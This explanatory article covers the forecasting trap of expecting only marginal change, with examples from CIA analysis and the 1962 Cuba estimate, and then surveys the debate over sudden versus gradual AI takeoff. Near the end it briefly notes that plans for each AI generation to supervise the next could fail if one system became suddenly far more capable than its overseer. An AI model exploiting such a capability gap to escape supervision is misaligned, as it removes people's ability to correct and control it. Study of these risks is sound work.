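# Expecting marginal change: an intelligence analysts' trap and the debate over sudden AI progress

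## How the trap got its name, from Heuer's mind-sets to the textbooks

Expecting marginal change is a forecasting mistake that teachers of intelligence analysis warn their students about. Analysts make it when they consider only futures that differ slightly from the present and so overlook possibilities such as a revolution or a technical breakthrough. Some accounts call it incrementalism. It is one of several "intuitive traps", the practical mistakes analysts make when a cognitive bias (a predictable error caused by mental shortcuts) shapes their work. The idea grew out of efforts to understand foreign governments, but it is also relevant to the newer dispute over whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden.

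Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, supplied most of the psychology behind the trap. He headed the methodology unit in the agency's political analysis office when he retired in 1979. Randolph Pherson, also a former CIA officer, supplied the vocabulary. He spent twenty-eight years in US intelligence, ending in 2000 as the national intelligence officer for Latin America. The third edition of their textbook, *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer and Pherson, 2020), presents sixty-six structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods that put an analyst's reasoning on paper so that others can check it.

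### Mind-sets

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Heuer wrote between 1978 and 1986 for internal use at the CIA. He chose experiments from cognitive psychology that seemed relevant to analysts and explained them in plain language. His central concept is the mind-set, the set of expectations through which an analyst interprets new information. He thought nobody could work without one, because people receive far more information than they could weigh from scratch. But he warned that mind-sets "tend to be quick to form but resistant to change."

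Gerald Fisher's 1967 series of drawings illustrates the point. A picture of a man changes in small steps into a picture of a woman. People shown only one particular drawing from the middle are equally likely to see a man or a woman. People who start from the man's end keep seeing a man well after a newcomer would see a woman, and those who start from the woman's end likewise keep seeing a woman. No single step is large enough to make them reconsider. Heuer used this to explain why gradual change often goes unnoticed, and why someone new to a country desk may spot what colleagues with ten years on the subject have missed.

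Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter found something similar in 1964 with photographs of everyday things, such as a fire hydrant or a dog on grass. They projected each picture out of focus and slowly sharpened it. The blurrier the picture was at the start, and the longer people looked at the blur, the sharper it had to become before they could identify it. Heuer reasoned that if this carries over to intelligence work, an analyst who follows a crisis from its first unclear reports is worse placed to understand it than a policymaker who first looks at it weeks later.

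Both experiments show people failing to notice change that has already happened, while expecting marginal change is a failure to imagine change still to come. It is reasonable to connect the two, since an analyst who has not noticed how much a country has already changed will base forecasts on an outdated picture of it, but the drawings do not test that connection.

The daily routine of intelligence work can make the problem worse. After the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the US intelligence agencies reviewed their own performance and blamed "incremental analysis". Analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with those of the day before, and had not gone back over the evidence as a whole. This way of working probably encourages incrementalism, which is a belief about the future, because today's file nearly always looks much like yesterday's. But an analyst could work through the file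 day by day and still keep the possibility of an invasion in view.

In his opening chapter, Heuer gives German reunification as an example of the harm a mind-set can do. The Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, and by October 1990 the two German states had united. Specialists on Germany at that time had learned the subject during four decades of division. Their knowledge of how each government behaved, what Moscow would tolerate and which statements were ritual depended on Germany staying divided. Heuer argued that when the underlying pattern shifts, the people who know the most have the most to unlearn. According to him, supervisors with more general backgrounds had to prod some of these specialists before they accepted the significance of changes already in progress.

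Heuer's example is thin evidence. He gives it two sentences, says only that it "seems to have happened", and identifies no analyst or document. He also doesn't count the times a generalist supervisor pressed a specialist to see a transformation that never came. The example does show that the failure he had in mind went beyond forecasting, since the specialists were slow to accept an upheaval that was already under way.

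### Anchors, memory and compound growth

One likely reason forecasters stay so close to the present is anchoring, the tendency to start from an initial estimate and adjust it too little. Heuer retells a well-known experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people what percentage of United Nations member countries were in Africa. Participants adjusted their answers from an arbitrary starting figure. Those who started at 10 percent gave an average answer of 25 percent, while those who started at 65 percent averaged 45 percent.

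Forecasters naturally start from the current state of affairs, which is more persuasive as a starting figure because it is true. Heuer describes a military analyst who must estimate a country's future output of tanks. If the analyst picks a single best figure and then adjusts it up and down to get high and low estimates, the range will usually be too narrow. In experiments where people gave ranges they were 98 percent sure of, the true value fell outside the range 40 to 50 percent of the time. This is closer to the trap than the United Nations question is, because these people did consider alternatives but kept them too close together. Neither experiment asked anyone to forecast political or technical change, so the link to the trap remains an inference. Heuer adds that the causes of anchoring are poorly understood and that knowing about it does not seem to cure it.

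Psychologists call a second mechanism availability, the tendency to judge how probable an event is by how easily one can recall or imagine something like it. Heuer wrote that the breakup of the Soviet Union was hard to imagine because it was so foreign to the experience of the previous fifty years. An anchored forecaster starts from the present and adjusts too little, while a forecaster relying on availability can't think of a story that leads to the distant outcome and so judges it improbable.

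A third mechanism is that people underestimate compound growth. In 1975 the psychologists W. A. Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria published *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, in which they asked people to extend exponentially growing number series and graphs by intuition. Often two-thirds of the subjects gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither special instructions about exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved the estimates.

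Arithmetic shows how errors of that size arise. Suppose a quantity stands at 100, having doubled over the past year. If it keeps doubling every year, it will reach 3,200 in five years. A forecaster who instead adds last year's increase of 50 each year will predict 350, about 11 percent of the right answer. The quantity grows to 32 times its present level just by continuing its old trend. So a person can fall into the trap without any discontinuity, meaning a jump well above what the past trend predicted.

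### When little change is the right forecast

A forecast of little change can still be reasonable. Most governments survive most years, and an analyst who ignored this base rate would forecast badly. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases.

Heuer explains it with a problem set in the Vietnam War. A fighter attacks an American reconnaissance plane at twilight, and the pilot identifies the fighter as Cambodian. Tests show that the pilot identifies such aircraft correctly 80 percent of the time. Of the fighters in the area, 85 percent are Vietnamese and 15 percent Cambodian. Most people conclude that the attacker was probably Cambodian, but it was more likely Vietnamese. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly report 12 of the 15 Cambodian planes and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian ones. Of the 29 reports of a Cambodian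 fighter, only 12, or 41 percent, would be right.

The same reasoning protects an analyst from treating every alarming cable as the start of a revolution, but it becomes less reliable over longer periods. Heuer mentions an event with a 5 percent chance of happening in any one month, and puts the chance over a year at 60 percent. He adds up the monthly chances; if they are independent, the correct figure is about 46 percent. With either figure, a forecaster who predicts that the event won't happen this month will be right nineteen times in twenty, but one who predicts that it won't happen this year will be right only about half the time. Expecting little change can therefore work well in a weekly bulletin and still be a serious fault in a five-year estimate.

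Heuer conceded that mind-sets in general help analysts get their work out on time in the long stretches between historic upheavals. Expecting marginal change is therefore a mistake only when an analyst expects nothing else. An analyst can sensibly put 90 percent on more of the same, provided that he or she leaves some probability for the alternatives and somebody has thought about what they would look like.

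### From "alternative analysis" to a list of traps

In the 1980s the CIA instructor Jack Davis taught what he called "alternative analysis", which meant weighing rival explanations and looking at events from another country's point of view. US intelligence agencies began using the phrase "structured analytic techniques" in 2005, according to textbook passages reproduced in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*. Those passages describe a core group of fifty techniques in eight categories. The textbook's second edition came out in 2014, and the third, with sixty-six techniques, in May 2020, almost two years after Heuer's death. Pherson also wrote a *Handbook of Analytic Tools and Techniques* and, with Katherine Hibbs Pherson, *Critical Thinking for Strategic Intelligence*.

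It is uncertain which of these works first printed the words "expecting marginal change". In 2017, Pherson and Mary Boardman published a paper on the biases and traps that analysts meet most often. The Mind Collection's *Intuitive Traps*, a blog article about the paper, credits Pherson with coining the general term "intuitive traps". The paper treats these traps as "manifestations of cognitive biases". The publisher's summary of *Clear Thinking*, a 2024 book by Pherson, Donner and Gnad, instead lists them beside cognitive biases and misapplied heuristics (rules of thumb, such as availability, used where they do not fit), as if each were a separate problem.

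The two names for this trap also differ slightly in meaning. The Mind Collection explains incrementalism as the assumption that change is always slow, while "marginal change" refers to how far the future lies from the present. Slow change can add up to a large change, as compound growth does, and a sudden change can be trivial. The article's example is Brazil's 7–1 defeat by Germany in the semi-final of the 2014 World Cup, which fits neither name well. Brazilian fans had failed to consider an extreme result in a single match, and no trend or status quo was involved. Such loose usage makes it easy to apply the label to any surprise after the fact.

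For their 2017 paper, Pherson and Boardman polled nine experienced US analysts with backgrounds in national security. According to The Mind Collection, a majority considered the most common trap to be projecting past experiences. Presuming patterns came second and incrementalism third, ahead of both favoring first-hand information and the halo effect.

Nine answers are too few to support a ranking. Each respondent is 11 percent of the sample, so a single change of mind could reorder the list. If three of the nine had named a given trap, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all analysts who would name it would run from about 7 to 70 percent. That interval assumes the nine were a random draw, which a small group of experienced analysts is unlikely to be. The poll also collected opinions about errors instead of counting the errors in old assessments.

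Heuer's own book contains a stronger objection to this sort of evidence. He describes an experiment in which nurses looked through 100 cards, each representing a patient, and judged whether a certain symptom went with a certain disease. Both appeared on 25 cards. In one run, 18 of 19 nurses saw at least a weak relationship, though the symptom was just as common among patients without the disease. More than half of the nurses had based their judgment only on the cards that showed both.

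An analyst who thinks back over a career is in much the same position. The memorable cases are those in which everyone expected small changes and a large one came. To learn whether narrow expectations lead to worse forecasts, one would also have to count the times analysts expected small changes and were right, the times they prepared for an upheaval that never came, and the times they prepared for one that did. The list of traps isn't based on such a count. It is easy to believe that analysts make this mistake, but no one knows how often they make it or how much harm it does compared with the opposite mistake of raising false alarms.

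Expecting marginal change is easy to confuse with some of the other traps on the list. Projecting past experiences, for example, means assuming that a familiar dynamic is at work because a new situation resembles an old one. This often leads to a forecast of little change, but it doesn't have to. Heuer notes that when American leaders considered sending troops to South Vietnam, two precedents came readily to mind: the failure of appeasement before the Second World War and the successful intervention in Korea. Projecting the first onto Vietnam led them to fear a catastrophe, rather than a small change, if they held back.

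Assuming a single solution means settling on one outcome when several are possible. An analyst who is certain that a regime will fall by spring makes that mistake but does not expect marginal change. The reverse case is harder to notice. A team may write five scenarios for a country's next decade, with the ruling party a little stronger in one and a little weaker in another, and feel that it has covered the possibilities. The team has avoided assuming a single solution, but it still expects marginal change, because the same party stays in power in all five scenarios.

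## The remedies taught to analysts and the evidence for them

Instructors teach analysts several techniques for widening the range of futures they consider. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) sets out twelve. In *The Tradecraft of Warning*, a talk to a Canadian security conference, Pherson (2021) picked out the ones he considers most effective.

The *Primer* offers the techniques as remedies for mind-sets in general. Pherson's target was much the same, the mental model that leads analysts to ignore or explain away reports that don't fit it. Neither source presents the techniques as a cure for expecting marginal change in particular. The Mind Collection discusses this trap under the name incrementalism, but its advice to use analytic techniques and work in teams covers every trap on its list. Any link between this trap and a particular technique is therefore inferred from how the technique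 works.

### How the techniques work

In a key assumptions check, analysts review their current view of a problem. They then write down every premise behind that view, challenge each one, and keep only those that must be true for the view to hold. *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends doing this at the start of a project. Pherson suggests repeating it at the end, in case the research has changed anything.

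*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes a CIA paper built around such a check. The CIA paper identifies four assumptions beneath a widely shared judgment. For each one, it weighs the evidence on both sides, notes gaps in the information and considers what would follow if the assumption were wrong. It also checks for signs that the assumption was once correct but no longer is. This last step bears most directly on expecting marginal change. For example, analysts may have twenty years of evidence that an army will obey its president, but all of it may date from when the soldiers were still being paid.

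In What If? analysis, analysts suppose that an unexpected event has already happened, explain how it could have come about, and list the signs that would have appeared along the way. This lets them skip the argument over whether the event is likely, where discussion of a remote possibility often stops. Artner and colleagues describe one such exercise, in which several US agencies imagined a damaging event and, without giving it a probability, worked out what might trigger it, what would affect its timing, and who might carry it out and how.

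High impact/low probability analysis is similar, but analysts choose the event because it would matter a great deal, and they openly treat it as unlikely. In Pherson's version, they write two or three scenarios and choose indicators for each, to give them some warning if one begins to unfold. A team can do all this and still keep its main forecast that little will change.

Quadrant crunching helps analysts produce alternatives that nobody has thought of yet. According to IrregularChat Wiki's *Quadrant Crunching*, which draws on a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson, analysts break their leading hypothesis into its component parts, pick out the critical dimensions, and combine these in two-by-two grids. If the hypothesis is that a president will serve out the term with a loyal army and a united party, one grid would pair the army (loyal or disloyal) with the party (united or split). Only one of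 the four boxes looks like the present, and the analysts have to describe the other three: a loyal army propping up a president whose party has split, a coup against a president with a united party, and a president whom both the army and the party have deserted.

The grid would make it hard for a team to write five scenarios that all keep the same party in power. But it covers only the dimensions the team chose, so it won't include a break that comes from elsewhere, such as a foreign invasion. The work also grows quickly, since four dimensions make six pairs, and each pair has four boxes, for a total of twenty-four.

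The last technique combines scenarios with indicators. Analysts pick the main forces and uncertainties that will shape a situation, vary them systematically to get several plausible futures, and decide in advance which observable events would point to each one. They then check for those events at regular intervals. The *Primer* includes an example table for tracking political instability, with rows for factors such as the government's capacity and legitimacy, opposition activity and the economy. Colleagues who disagree about a country can argue about whether an agreed sign has appeared, which is less personal than arguing about whose judgment is better.

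Writing scenarios doesn't guarantee that analysts will consider a wide range of outcomes, though. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper on how international trends might affect stability in an important country. The analysts wrote several scenarios, but discussed only how much difficulty each would cause the country and left out anything that would seriously threaten the regime's survival. They had used a structured technique and, on this account, still expected marginal change.

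### Two of the techniques applied to Cuba

The *Primer* lists seven strategic assumptions that US analysts failed to challenge, from the belief in 1941 that Japan would avoid all-out war to the belief in 2003 that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. The third is that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. Sherman Kent led the CIA board that drafted the mistaken 1962 estimate, and his *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) explains how his colleagues had reasoned. From his account, one can reconstruct with hindsight what two of the techniques might have exposed, though analysts in 1962 might have filled in the steps differently.

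On 19 September 1962 the US intelligence agencies completed an estimate of the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. They concluded that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They acknowledged that medium-range missiles would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but judged that deploying them there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October American aerial photographs showed the missiles.

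A key assumptions check would have started from the view that Moscow would not send strategic missiles. Kent's account suggests three premises behind it:

- Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and would be cautious again.
- They understood how strongly Americans felt about a Communist government in Cuba.
- They would therefore see that missiles carried too great a risk.

The second premise is the weak one, because even a cautious government will take a dangerous step if it wrongly believes the step is safe. The estimators came close to noticing this when they wrote that a decision to send light bombers or submarines would depend heavily on whether Moscow thought it could do so without provoking American military action.

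Challenging that premise would have meant asking what anyone knew about how Moscow read American opinion. Kent later suggested that Soviet leaders might have taken American acceptance of setbacks at the Bay of Pigs, in Berlin and in Laos as a sign of weakening resolve. All three were public knowledge by September 1962, so an analyst could have raised the point then. The check would have shown that an important premise had little support, but not that missiles were on their way.

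For a What If? analysis, the estimators would have imagined that it was December and that Soviet missiles stood ready in Cuba. They would then have needed a motive to explain how this had happened. They already believed that Moscow was arming Cuba to deter an invasion, and the Soviets might have thought that long-range missiles, which they would still describe as defensive, would strengthen the deterrent. The Soviets would then have changed their means drastically without changing their aim. Kent admitted that the estimators had not argued this way, although they did consider whether Moscow would send missiles.

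The exercise would also have produced a list of things to watch for, though it is hard to say how much the list would have helped. Observers had sent in more than a thousand reports from Cuba in the six months before 14 October. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could relate to offensive weapons, and Kent thought that only two or three of those should have made anyone stop and think. None of those two or three had arrived by 19 September, but a list might have helped analysts recognise them sooner in the twenty-five days between then and 14 October. Kent doubted that this would have changed much, because he thought the new reports justified only softening the estimate's language.

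Kent was also sceptical of attempts to imitate an adversary's thinking. One intelligence service had set up a mock Kremlin staff that included former Communists. The staff produced impeccable Marxist solutions, but he thought no real Soviet leader would have paid attention to them. His own explanation for the error was that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

Cuba is an imperfect example of expecting marginal change, because the estimators did consider whether the Soviets would make a large change by basing missiles on the island. They rejected the possibility because it did not fit past Soviet behaviour. A technique that only adds possibilities would have made no difference, since they had already considered the missiles. A key assumptions check looks more promising because it would have tested their reason for dismissing them.

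### What reviews and experiments have found

Artner and colleagues examined 63 intelligence papers to see how analysts used structured techniques. The sample comprised 29 CIA assessments from a two-week period in July 2014, 14 papers from the same month by the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies, and 20 randomly selected CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013. Eighteen of the 63 used or mentioned a structured technique, and alternative scenarios were the most common technique.

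The papers without such techniques are the best available evidence that working analysts expect marginal change. In the 23 CIA assessments in that group, analysts generally gave a single forecast, in which the status quo or current trends continued, without stating or questioning the assumptions behind it. The outlook sections of the 2013 papers without techniques were much the same. A few of the National Intelligence Council's papers mentioned unlikely events or alternative outcomes without using a formal technique.

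Papers that used the techniques covered a wider range of outcomes and implications than those that did not. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a paper with alternative scenarios has more than one outcome by definition. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for questions that already had many possible answers. All the papers that used them dealt with uncertain future developments, whereas some of the others addressed factual questions about the past or present. The reviewers relied on their own judgment of quality and warned against generalising from so small a sample.

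Most importantly, the reviewers did not check whether any of the forecasts came true. Their results show that analysts often forecast continuity, but not how often those forecasts were wrong. The results also don't show whether the wider range of outcomes included the one that happened.

The controlled experiments that Artner and colleagues found gave mixed results. In a study published in 2000 by the Joint Military Intelligence College, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In 2004 the Mitre Corporation tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which people use the same evidence to try to disprove several explanations. The method reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only among participants with no professional background in intelligence.

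The psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments bear more directly on the remedies for this trap. In a 2005 book he described two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson replied that intelligence agencies don't use scenarios to predict, only to outline futures that policymakers may have to face. This is a fair defence of scenarios as an aid to planning. But because of the availability heuristic, a reader who has just finished a vivid account of a coup will probably think a coup more likely, whatever the analyst intended.

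A much larger survey suggests that the effect is real. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated how likely various statements were to be true. Most of the statements concerned current facts, but some were forecasts. The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time.

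Friedman also tested whether the wording of a question pushed people towards saying yes. He asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two questions should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs, the sum averaged 110 percent, and it exceeded 100 in 244 of them. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false.

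Friedman suggests that this bias may help explain why foreign policy analysts tend to overrate the chance of a change in the status quo. That tendency can coexist with expecting marginal change, although the two seem opposed. An analyst may never think of a coup unprompted and still overestimate its probability once asked about it. If so, techniques that put dramatic events in front of analysts may help them consider such events but also encourage them to overestimate the probabilities. Friedman advises judging several possibilities together, so that a higher figure for one means a lower figure for the others. However, his survey measured quick individual answers, and he did not test this advice on teams writing real assessments.

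### False alarms and the cost of being unprepared

The main objection to all these remedies is that most years resemble the year before, so an analyst who keeps raising the alarm will usually be wrong. Kent saw a particular danger in worst-case estimates, which list everything an adversary could do and treat it all as possible. These estimates protect the analyst from blame, but readers either grow tired of the "cry of wolf" and ignore the warning that matters, or become frightened and choose a bad policy.

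A simple example shows how strong the objection is. Suppose a major break with the past comes in one year out of twenty, and there are three forecasters, each with a fixed probability of a break that they repeat every year. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the break happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

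| Forecast each year | Score in a quiet year | Score in a break year | Average over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

The forecaster who says 5 percent has the odds exactly right but scores only slightly better than the one who rules out a break. The forecaster who says 30 percent has by far the worst average score, despite looking wisest when the break comes. An agency that judged its analysts by this score alone would have good reason to discourage alarm but little reason to stop analysts from expecting marginal change.

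Experience would not necessarily correct the mistake either. If each year's chance is independent of the others, there is a 36 percent probability that twenty years will pass without a break, and a forecaster who always says zero would then have a perfect record.

The figures also show that general caution about one's own judgment doesn't solve the problem. Friedman advises officials who think something unlikely to treat its chances as closer to 40 percent than 10 percent. That advice suits his survey, in which statements officials rated at 10 percent were true 32 percent of the time. But for an event that happens in one year out of twenty, always forecasting 40 percent would give an average score of 0.17, worse than any of the three in the table.

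The reply to the objection is that accuracy isn't all that matters, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose a government can spend 1 unit a year on preparation that fully prevents the 100-unit loss a break would otherwise cause. Over twenty years with one break, a government that always prepares spends 20 units, and one that never prepares loses 100. Preparing is the right choice even though, in any given year, there will most likely be no break. With these numbers, it is worthwhile whenever the annual chance of a break is above 1 percent.

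The small difference between 0 and 5 percent in the table therefore matters a great deal, because a government will prepare if it believes the 5 percent forecaster but not if it believes the 0 percent one. The 30 percent forecaster, despite the poor score, also leads the government to the right decision here, but would not always do so. If preparation cost 10 units a year, a government that believed the 30 percent forecast would pay for it, although the expected loss from doing nothing is only 5 units.

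Preparation also has to prevent enough damage to justify its cost. If it prevented only a tenth of the damage, a government would spend 1 unit a year to save an average of half a unit, and would do better to accept the risk.

Warning offices face the same problem as individual forecasters, since their value is hard to see in quiet years. Pherson recommends that agencies keep separate warning analysts to look for whatever does not fit the prevailing view, alongside the regular analysts who build and maintain it. Early in his career he ran an office that watched 26 countries for signs of instability. He said it never missed a call but closed because the people it served saw no need for a separate warning department. The published summary of his talk gives no figure for the office's false alarms, so it is impossible to tell whether those people were wrong.

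## Sudden or gradual AI progress: the debate since 2008

AI researchers and economists have argued since 2008 about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some expect takeoff to last days or weeks and to begin with little warning, while others expect years of visible, accelerating change. The best-known defenders of the gradual view have forecast faster economic growth than the world has ever seen, so their view is not simply a case of expecting marginal change.

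### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, forecast in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that human-level machine intelligence would change society more dramatically than farming or industry had. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he wrote that if the next transition resembled the last two, growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold, and the world economy, which doubles in about 15 years, would soon double in a week to a month. However, dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months.

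The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this forecast still relied too heavily on the past. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in which he and Hanson argued; "foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast. Yudkowsky argued that all earlier growth had depended on something that stayed nearly fixed. Scientists build on one another's discoveries, but with the same kind of brain the first farmers had. He argued that an AI that could redesign itself would also improve its ability to make further improvements.

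Yudkowsky compared an AI improving itself to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings grow in a straight line, *y = mt*. If the owner reinvests it, growth is proportional to the amount accumulated, *dy/dt = my*, and the total rises exponentially. He expected a self-improving AI either to run out of improvements quickly or to improve explosively. He thought growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

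The equation alone doesn't support that conclusion, because *m* can take any value. The quantity doubles in about 14 years if *m* is 0.05 a year, and in five days if *m* is 50. Yudkowsky had other reasons for expecting a high value, such as the large stock of computing power that a better program could suddenly put to use. He conceded that nobody could calculate the path in advance.

Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and hoped to use such tools to build better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought Engelbart failed because most tools need thousands of small insights from a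 large community of builders and users, as well as a few key ones. Yudkowsky thought the reason was that too little of what the team produced improved its own ability to invent.

Earlier in the debate, Yudkowsky had objected that anyone who extended past growth curves to a self-improving AI was "drawing the wrong graph". Such curves plot output against time, but he thought the important relationship was between the intelligence going in and the inventions coming out. He accepted such extrapolation for smaller innovations. If drugs began adding five IQ points at a time, he could believe that the economy would double every seven years, because human brains would still be doing the inventing. Hanson replied that if changes to the process of invention mattered most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, yet the three increases looked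 similar in size.

Both men expected a break with the past. They disagreed mainly about whether a single small project could get far ahead of everyone else, and about how much one could infer about this from the history of economic growth.

### Christiano's continuous takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, roughly four times the rate implied by Hanson's 15-year doubling. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier called a takeoff "slow" if it lasted decades or centuries and "moderate" if it lasted months or years, so Christiano's slow takeoff could well be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

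Christiano expects AI that is "merely very powerful" to arrive years before AI that is incredibly powerful. The first might raise economic growth to 50 percent a year, and the second to 100 percent. On this view, AI changes the world sooner than it would in a sudden takeoff, because weaker systems have large effects first. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that largely agrees with Christiano, explains that most technologies improve continuously because they combine many small inventions, and a version that lacks a few of them usually still works. If engineers can do something well after a year, they can probably do it slightly less well after 0.9 years. Guns, for example, were worse weapons than crossbows at first and improved through many changes.

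The essay allows two exceptions. A few people can leap ahead when hardly anyone else is trying, as the Wright brothers did with powered flight. A technology can also be useless until every part is in place, as the atomic bomb was. Too many companies want advanced AI for the first exception to apply, so anyone arguing for a jump has to show that advanced AI, like the bomb, would be useless until every part is in place.

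Yudkowsky's side cites human evolution as some evidence for sudden progress. Human brains differ modestly from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans build rockets, which may mean that intelligence becomes far more powerful once some last component is in place. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a small change could produce a large gain in those skills. AI companies, in contrast, constantly work to improve useful abilities.

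The two camps agree on more than their labels suggest. Christiano has said that nearly everyone in AI safety thinks progress will already have exploded by the time AI reaches human level, and that they disagree about what happens before then. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The answer matters for safety work because some researchers hope to have each generation of AI help supervise the next, slightly more capable one. That could work even in a very fast takeoff if the steps between generations stay small. It would probably fail if one system were suddenly far more capable than its supervisor.

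### What AI Impacts found in older technologies

AI Impacts looked at the history of other technologies to get a base rate for sudden progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now stands at 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large. A jump is robust if, in the researchers' judgment, it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

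They examined 38 trends. Twenty contained at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 contained a large one. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first intercontinental missile and the atomic bomb. Explosives had become only about four times as powerful for their weight over the previous thousand years, but the first nuclear weapons were more than two thousand times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives.

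Some famous inventions made less difference than their reputations suggest. Penicillin caused no jump in the decline of American deaths from syphilis. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, also contained no jump of more than ten years' progress. Chess programs improved steadily from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in earlier results, but those results covered just two years, a very short period to extrapolate from.

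The researchers chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat the rates of jumps they found as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The sample is also lopsided, since four of the ten large, robust events come from measures of how fast people, messages or weapons could cross the Atlantic.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. The average trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, or 1 percent over a decade, but such jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all progress. A forecaster might therefore start near 1 percent when estimating the chance that AI will jump in the next ten years, but near 14 percent when estimating the chance that it will pass a particular level of ability during a jump. If AI is now improving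 much faster than most technologies did, the yearly figure is probably too low for AI.

Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect progress to stay faster than it was before.

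AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) discusses artificial general intelligence, or AI with the broad abilities of a person. It reports no compelling argument that a large jump in AI is more likely than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies" would suggest, but calls the question open. The phrase "extremely low" needs some care, because in May 2020 the page still cited only about five verified jumps of more than ten years, although a month earlier Grace had reported 63 events that caused one. Part of the gap may come from the choice of measures, since the page counts only natural and desirable ones. Grace found that jumps were much more frequent in incidental features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well a technology does its job.

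### How the trend and the measure change the answer

Whether a result counts as a discontinuity depends on the trend the forecaster assumed. Suppose a measure of AI ability reads 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years. The last step was 4, so one forecaster expects the measure to keep rising by 4 a year. Another notices that it has doubled every year and expects it to double again. The table shows how each forecaster would see two possible readings for the fifth year.

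| Trend assumed | Reading due in year five | If the reading is 64 | If the reading is 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises by 4 a year | 12 | 13 years ahead | 1 year ahead |
| Doubles every year | 16 | 2 years ahead | On trend |

By AI Impacts' standard, a reading of 64 is a moderate discontinuity for the first forecaster but not a discontinuity for the second. A reading of 16 isn't a discontinuity for either, though it would surprise someone who expected only a small step beyond 8.

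The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, shows the same problem in real data. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warship size had followed a steeper, hyperbolic curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that. Christiano similarly sees AI as the next part of a hyperbolic trend in the world economy that already includes the Industrial Revolution, while someone who extrapolates only the past century would see the same growth as a break.

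Whether progress looks sudden also depends on how it is measured. Suppose an AI system's accuracy on each step of a task rises from 90 percent to 99 percent. Its chance of completing ten steps without a mistake rises from about 35 percent to 90 percent, and its chance of completing a hundred rises from about 0.003 percent to 37 percent. An engineer who tracks accuracy per step sees a gain of nine percentage points, while a customer who needs the hundred-step task sees a product that almost always failed begin to work more than a third of the time.

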